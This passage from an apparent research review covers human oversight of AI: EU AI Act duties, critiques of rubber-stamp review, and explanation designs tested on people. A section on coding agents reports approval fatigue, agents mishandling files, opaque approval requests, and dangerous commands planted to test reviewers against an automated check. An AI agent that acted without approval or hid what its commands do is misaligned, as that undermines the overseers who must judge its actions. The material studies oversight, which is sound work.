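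Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to Sterz and colleagues, the Commission's first draft mentioned this only in its non-binding preamble, and the Council and Parliament moved it into the binding text. Green's criticism of empty oversight appeared during those negotiations, but legislators may not have read it.

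Article 26 does not specify how much time an overseer needs. A court might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time to read a file, but Corrêa and colleagues list the lack of rules on the duration of oversight among the Act's gaps. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them. Banks can meet the general duty to monitor the system by following the internal governance rules of financial law.

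Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The deployer must have based the decision on a high-risk system's output, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so a loan applicant still has this right if a loan officer signs off on the decision. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

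BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, writes in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it successfully called for the right to explanation. AlgoSoc adds that the article establishing this right entered the Act with little discussion of its implications. Consumer advocates had long made the same argument as the philosophers, that people cannot challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. There is no sign that experiments on which explanations people understand influenced the article, which does not specify what makes an explanation meaningful.

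### Ben Green's 41 policies

The AI Act was still a proposal when Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. They comprised 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American risk scores for criminal courts and child welfare. He sorted them by their main principle:

| Approach | Documents | Example |
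|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions that are "solely" automated | 20 | GDPR Article 22 |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive for federal agencies |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

Green found these documents through searches, academic articles and news reports, so the counts may not represent all such policies. Ten of the 14 documents that stress discretion are the ones about American risk scores.

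Green first argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. Restrictions on solely automated decisions have little effect in courts and welfare offices, where a person usually makes the final decision anyway. Twelve of these laws let people request a human review afterwards, but someone the decision has already harmed must make the request. Policies that stress discretion assume that people override the right outputs, whereas in most of the studies Green reviewed, their overrides made decisions worse. Policies that require "meaningful" input do not define it, but they suggest that an overseer should be able to disagree with the system, understand it, and consider everything relevant. Green answers that people override badly, that explanations often increase trust in wrong advice, and that automation bias persists after training.

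Green's second criticism is that oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the case of Eric Loomis, whose judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness but allowed judges to use it because they could depart from the score. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green finds this contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence when it can improve sentencing only by changing some.

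Oversight also gives managers someone to blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief said, "What failed was a horrible investigation". The officers had investigated badly, but the department's leaders had chosen to use a system that the chief himself had said was wrong 96% of the time.

### Approval before use

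Green proposes two stages of *institutional oversight* before an agency may use an algorithm for important decisions. He does not want to remove people and let algorithms decide.

In the first stage, the agency must justify the algorithm in writing. Green would forbid some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the system. For the rest, the agency must consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the algorithm can do most of the work. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the algorithm may assist only if research shows that it helps.

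If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency must show that they can oversee it. Green suggests quick experiments with laypeople to find the main problems, then experiments with the staff who will use the system. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring overrides for problems such as racial disparities.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can reject it. Green modeled this on Cambridge, Massachusetts. Since 2018, city departments there have needed the council's approval, after a public meeting, before using surveillance technology.

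Later evidence suggests that Green's first criticism was too broad. Child-welfare teams in Colorado who could consult a score made decisions that led to fewer injuries, and Danish recruiters produced fairer lists when they added their own searches to an AI's suggestions. Green himself acknowledged that Allegheny staff had caught many of their tool's errors. But these successes strengthen the case for his remedy, because if oversight works in one office and fails in another, an agency needs evidence from its own staff. The case for the second stage is weaker, because a council can approve a report without reading it, just as an officer can approve a score without checking it.

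### The case for keeping the overseer

Corrêa and colleagues defend individual oversight on three grounds. An overseer may correct errors and bias. She can be held legally liable, unlike a machine. And she can respond to a person's circumstances, like a teacher who learns that a failing student is looking after siblings and extends a deadline. They accept that overseers may lack time or knowledge or may trust the system too much, but still regard oversight as a worthwhile extra safeguard. In their view, the Act only partly delivers these benefits, in part because it includes too little on oversight by the organisation.

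The argument from empathy is the strongest of the three because institutional oversight cannot replace empathy, since a council that approves a grading system will never meet the student. The argument from liability is risky without the other two, because an overseer who is there mainly to take the liability is in a moral crumple zone.

Sterz and colleagues warn against dismissing human oversight before anyone has defined what would make it effective. Green objects to relying on overseers without evidence. Sterz and colleagues' position is compatible with his, since they describe what that evidence would have to show.

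### Testing the overseer

An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was a proposal, recommended that providers of high-risk systems run randomised trials to test whether people can oversee the systems. It added that nobody should use a system in its existing form if overseers could not prevent its biases. Article 14 of the Act, as adopted, does not require such trials.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways an auditor could check compliance. One is a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has been told about automation bias and adequately trained, and whether there is a stop button. The other is to watch overseers at work and count the errors they catch.

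The officer with 90 seconds per file could pass the checklist and still miss the failed direct debit. An observed test would reveal this, but it takes a lot of time. If 2% of the system's outputs are wrong and he reviews 300 files a day, he will see about six errors a day, so an auditor would need almost seven days to watch him handle 40. If he caught 24 of them, his measured hit rate would be 60%, but his true rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 75%. The auditor could plant extra errors to save time, but seeing more errors than usual may make the officer more alert.

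Langer and colleagues add that results from one workplace may not apply to another, that nobody knows how often to repeat a test, and that small firms may be unable to afford it. There may be no agreed right answer to test against for unfair outputs. They suggest starting with a checklist and testing overseers only when its results are unclear. That would save money, but a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, as it does for this officer. Random spot checks would catch some of these cases.

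### The position in late 2026

The duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not yet apply. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. If a type of system is already on the market when the rules start, providers may keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until they significantly change its design.

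The same regulation weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to help staff learn about it. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says the EU has mainly given itself more time.

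Article 86 is in a different chapter and has applied since 2 August 2026, because the regulation did not postpone it. But the right it gives depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the regulation postponed the rules for that classification. A refused applicant who relied on Article 86 today might therefore first have to argue that the bank's system already counts as high-risk.

The Commission's draft guidelines on classification would close a loophole much like the one in the GDPR. Some systems on the Act's list can be exempt from the high-risk rules, for example if they perform only a narrow procedural task. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the draft says that adding a human reviewer does not make a system exempt if the reviewer cannot overturn its output in practice. The Commission consulted on the draft until 23 June 2026, and the lawyer Jade Kowalski (2026)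 still described it as a draft in August.

Technical standards are supposed to turn Article 14 into something an auditor can check. A company that follows a published standard of this kind is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission requested the standards in 2023 from Europe's standards bodies, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

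Langer and colleagues name two projects on oversight, the European "trustworthiness framework" and the international guideline ISO/IEC 42105. The first part of the European framework was in public consultation until 20 August 2026, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). Sterz and colleagues warn that a standard modelled too closely on Article 14's list might not satisfy a court, which would still have to decide whether the oversight was effective.

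Article 22 of the GDPR could also change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording it as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. A company could then rely on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision instead. The July 2026 regulation does not include this change because it does not amend the GDPR.

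### Canada, Washington State and the United Kingdom

Canada requires more human involvement when the stakes are higher. Under the 2021 version of its directive, which Green examined, federal agencies could automate minor decisions, but a human had to make the final decision if the likely impact was high or very high. Agencies also had to assess a system's impact in advance, which resembles the first stage of Green's proposal, but they did not have to show that people could oversee the system.

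Washington State's 2020 law covers only state and local agencies' use of facial recognition. It requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that use the technology, by someone with the authority to change the result. Green counts it among the few laws that require more than a human's presence, but criticises them all for setting no standard for judging whether a review is meaningful.

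The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rule after leaving the EU but relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most solely automated decisions if the organisation informs the people affected and lets them contest the result and obtain human intervention. The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. It also turned the regulators' warning about rubber-stamping into law by treating a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. When judging whether human involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which includes credit scoring.

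## How this research shaped explanation tools and oversight designs

A law can require meaningful human involvement, but whether loan officers think for themselves also depends on how their screen presents the score. If they see it before anything else, they may never form their own view. Researchers have drawn on findings about how people use advice to design several alternatives, and have tested most of them on people.

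### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, started from the finding that explanations often fail to stop people from accepting an AI's wrong advice. They suspected that people form a general impression of how good the AI is rather than studying each explanation, and that the presence of an explanation can improve that impression. If so, better explanations will help little unless something makes people think about them.

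*Cognitive forcing*, a technique borrowed from medicine, interrupts a quick judgment as someone makes it. For example, doctors may have to pause or name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Buçinca and colleagues tried three versions with AI advice. Some people made a decision and could revise it after seeing the advice, some saw the advice only if they clicked a button, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it.

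The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with a similar-tasting one that had little. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but for a quarter of the meals it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
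| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers on meals where the AI was wrong, though people without AI still did much better on those meals. It did not significantly raise overall accuracy, so people probably lost about as much on the meals the AI got right as they gained on the ones it got wrong.

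Whether cognitive forcing lowers user satisfaction is less certain. People rated the forced versions as more complex, but did not trust or like them significantly less. The main evidence that it does is a correlation: people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A bank that lets its officers pick their favourite screen might therefore get the one that leads them to miss the most errors. Buçinca and colleagues also found that cognitive forcing helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than it helped others.

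Later results are mixed. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) gave 108 people AI advice on meals for diabetics. Asking participants how confident they were, or asking them questions about the advice, did not significantly improve their accuracy. But each group had only 18 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

For the officer with 300 files a day, a 30-second wait on each would take up two and a half hours, unless he read the file while he waited. Deciding before seeing the advice would take less time. Child-welfare teams in Douglas County were already supposed to decide first, and they almost never changed a decision after seeing the score. Deciding first may protect people from bad advice partly by making them less open to any advice.

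### Evidence for several answers

Tim Miller proposed a bigger change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Usually the system recommends an answer and gives reasons for it, which is little help to someone who suspects a different answer is right. In Miller's *hypothesis-driven support*, the person picks a possible answer and the system shows the evidence for and against it. The system doesn't have to recommend an answer. It can also compare the evidence for two answers, which fits Miller's earlier conclusion that people want to know why one thing happened and not another.

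Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that measures how strongly each fact supports each answer:

weight of evidence = log (how common the fact is when the answer is true ÷ how common it is when the answer is false)

A positive weight supports the answer and a negative one counts against it. Suppose a bank distinguishes three outcomes for a loan, all equally common, and knows how many borrowers in each group had recently missed a payment:

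| Outcome | Missed a payment, this group | Missed a payment, other two groups | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repays on time | 5% | 35% | −1.95 |
| Repays late | 40% | 17.5% | +0.83 |
| Defaults | 30% | 22.5% | +0.29 |

A system that recommended refusal could truthfully list the missed payment as evidence that the applicant will default. The officer can see only from the comparison that the missed payment points more strongly to late repayment than to default. Le and colleagues also let people discount a fact they consider unimportant. For instance, a doctor examining a photograph of skin should ignore thick hair even if the model gives it a high weight. An officer who knew that the bank's direct debit had failed could likewise discount the missed payment.

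In their main experiment, 302 laypeople judged whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The researchers chose houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

| What people saw | Agreed with wrong predictions | Disagreed with right predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the evidence for it | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence, with the prediction hidden | 54% | 41% |
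| Evidence on all three prices, with the prediction hidden | 53% | 24% |

People who saw the evidence on all three prices took no longer than the others, and their confidence matched their accuracy slightly better. But hiding the prediction seems to explain the whole drop in agreement with wrong predictions, because agreement fell just as far in the second group. The extra evidence led people to reject fewer correct predictions.

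Whether this is an improvement depends on how accurate the model is. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right more than about 76% of the time, the ordinary recommendation would lead to fewer of these two kinds of mistake in total. The evidence can also mislead. For one house, all of it favoured a medium price, and every participant in a follow-up study who saw the evidence on all three prices chose medium, although the actual price was high.

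A second trial, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, was less encouraging. In it, 290 people decided whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Those with hypothesis-driven support were no more accurate than the others and took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who got a plain recommendation. The "hidden bias" is that recommendations changed how much evidence people required, and here they led people to accept a theme on less evidence. This was not obviously a mistake, because people without AI were very reluctant to accept a theme at all.

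Some software now provides hypothesis-driven support, though mostly for research. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) offers a public programming package and demonstrates it on images of possible skin cancers. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed clinicians who used an AI system's graphs to compare its individual predictions with their own assessments. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes having several models exchange arguments about the competing answers, somewhat as in debate, but this is still a research agenda.

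### Short lists with a guarantee

Another design gives people a short list of possible answers, called a prediction set. The list gets longer when the model is less certain, and a technique called conformal prediction guarantees how often the list will contain the right answer.

Suppose a hospital wants the list of diagnoses a doctor sees to include the right one at least 90% of the time. For 99 past cases with known diagnoses, it records the probability the model gave to the right diagnosis. It ranks these from highest to lowest and finds that the 90th is 15%. From then on, the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives a patient 60% for pneumonia, 25% for bronchitis, 10% for asthma and 5% for tuberculosis, the doctor sees the first two. If it gives another patient 96% for pneumonia, the doctor sees only that.

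The guarantee holds because a new case is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90. This assumes that new patients resemble the old ones. A bank would struggle to meet this assumption because it has results only for the applicants it accepted. The rate is also an average, so the list could still leave out the right answer much more often for one group of patients than for another.

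*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared variable-length lists of possible answers with no help and with lists that always had three items. People identified objects photographed from odd angles, emotions in online comments, and the types of names in sentences. The variable lists averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 items and contained the right answer nearly as often as the three-item lists. People were more accurate with the variable lists than with the three-item lists in all three tasks, though not always faster than people with no help. No group saw only the model's best guess, so the trial does not show that a list is better than an ordinary recommendation.

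Some systems require people to choose from the list. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports that people were more often right when the list was shorter. But if the list leaves out the right answer, even someone who would have found it alone must get it wrong. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, developed a way to keep this harm below a chosen rate, and found that reducing it can lower average accuracy. If people may go outside the list, a doctor who strongly suspects an unlisted diagnosis has to decide whether this is one of the 10% of cases in which the list is wrong. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the theory doesn't specify how best to use a list.

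### A framework for the whole organisation

These designs help one person with one decision. Gaube and colleagues' 2026 framework is for organisations that must arrange oversight of a whole system. The framework has two layers. The *task layer* is the work the AI helps with, along with the people who use the AI and the rules they follow. The *oversight layer* is the work of watching the task layer and intervening, which needs its own staff, tools and rules. The same person can work in both layers, as the loan officer does.

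The framework draws on much of the research on overseers. It treats monitoring as signal detection and covers whether overseers have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. Its requirement that overseers be able to act on what they see comes from Sterz and colleagues' conditions.

Organisations apply the framework by filling in a template. They first describe the task, the AI system, the people and the organisation. Then they describe the oversight at each of three levels, including how overseers monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene. One worked example covers an AI system that looks for bleeding in brain scans. It marks suspicious areas and moves urgent scans up the queue, but can fail if the patient moved during the scan or recently had surgery.

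| Level | Overseers | What they monitor | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reading the scan | One patient's scan and the AI's output | Override the AI, get a second opinion, alert the stroke team |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Patterns of alerts, overrides and incidents over weeks or months | Restrict or suspend the AI, have it retrained |
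| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators | Audit records, reports of harm | Order retraining, impose penalties, withdraw certification |

Suppose the AI misses a small bleed in a blurred scan. The radiologist sees it, overrides the AI and reports the discrepancy. At the monthly review, a safety team notices that most of these reports came after the hospital changed how it takes scans. The team suspends the AI for the affected scans and informs the seller. If a patient was harmed, the hospital also reports this to the regulator, which can order changes at other hospitals.

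The radiologist's report connects the levels, a link that was missing when Allegheny County's call screeners worked around wrong scores.

Gaube and colleagues completed the template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin pumps and brain scans. Completing it for hiring showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Nobody has yet shown that using the template reduces harm, and an organisation could complete it without fixing anything. The brain-scan version lists "time pressure, interruptions, and high workload" as constraints on the radiologist, but the template does not require the hospital to give her more time.

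### Approving what an agent does

Time is an especially serious problem when people oversee AI agents that write software. An agent may need to run hundreds of commands in a session, and many agents ask the user to approve each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the AI company's coding agent, describes the resulting *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

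Agents' requests for approval are often numerous and hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review was a factor in 105 of them, mostly because people had let the agent act without asking. In 31 cases, the request gave users too little information. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine but does not show what the script will do.

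People's attention also seems to decline with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 people. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote fewer detailed comments. Over the same period, approval of human-written code fell. Some reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was usually good, so the figures do not prove that they became careless.

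Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that gives stronger evidence of inattention. The company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with its agent and replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

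In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual users and small teams. It asks the user for approval only in certain cases, such as when it has blocked three actions in a row. The company had a commercial interest in the result, since fewer interruptions make its product more useful. The testers were also not risking their own files. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and the rate at which the check blocks harmless commands matters too. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these limitations to justify relying on users to approve every action.

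Designers have tried other ways to ask people for approval less often. One is a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can act freely because it cannot damage anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic that sandboxing cut approval requests by 84%, but warns that a sandbox works only if someone sets it up correctly. Another way is to let users write rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares this approach with individual approvals and automated review. These rules may not fit a situation that comes up later.

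A third option is to have people approve the agent's plan instead of each step. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for single actions. Many probably rejected a plan because they wanted something else rather than because it was dangerous, but the difference suggests that they read plans more carefully. Experienced users may be moving towards a similar arrangement on their own. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), they approve actions automatically more often than beginners do, but also interrupt the agent more often. In the European guidelines' terms, this is a shift from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight.

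### How often researchers test explanations on people

Most methods for explaining AI have never gone through trials like these. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They searched the titles and abstracts for terms such as "user test" and "human evaluation" and read the 253 papers that matched. Only 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation method on people.

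The true share is almost certainly higher, because Suh and colleagues did not check the other 18,001 papers and their search terms did not include "user study", a common name for such a test. They argue that the share would be only 7% even if they had missed nine out of ten tests. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), which reviewed a much smaller set of papers from 2014 to 2020, found user studies in 22% of them, and that share hardly changed over the years. Fewer than a quarter of those studies, or about 5% of all the papers, involved experts in the relevant field.

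Some of the tests were also poor. Suh and colleagues found 13 papers that did not report how many people took part. They found others that only asked people whether they thought the method was explainable, which is unreliable because people can believe they understand something when they don't.

### Why uptake is slow

Many developers don't run either kind of test, partly because of cost. Laypeople are fairly cheap to test, and Cresswell and colleagues paid their participants £1,500 in total for three tasks, but they are the wrong people to test. Doctors and judges cost more and are much harder to recruit, which is why Buçinca and colleagues used decisions about meals instead.

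Computer scientists and psychologists also disagree about what counts as proof. Many of the papers without user tests offered other evidence, such as measurements of the model's performance or a mathematical argument. Others claimed that the method was understandable by design. A computational test is the right evidence for faithfulness, but it cannot show that an explanation helps an officer find a mistake, and a paper can meet its own field's standards without evidence of that.

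Knowing the social science does not seem to make researchers more likely to run tests on people either. Of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues selected, 11 cited an earlier survey in which Miller and others had called for such tests. Only six of the 11 included one, about the same proportion as among the other papers.

Ethical principles are too general to build from, so Gaube and colleagues designed their template to turn them into concrete procedures. A programmer can't do much with an instruction to "ensure meaningful oversight", but she could easily follow one to show the bank's own payment records beside every missed payment. To write that instruction, someone must first study the officer's work closely enough to know why he misses the failed direct debit.
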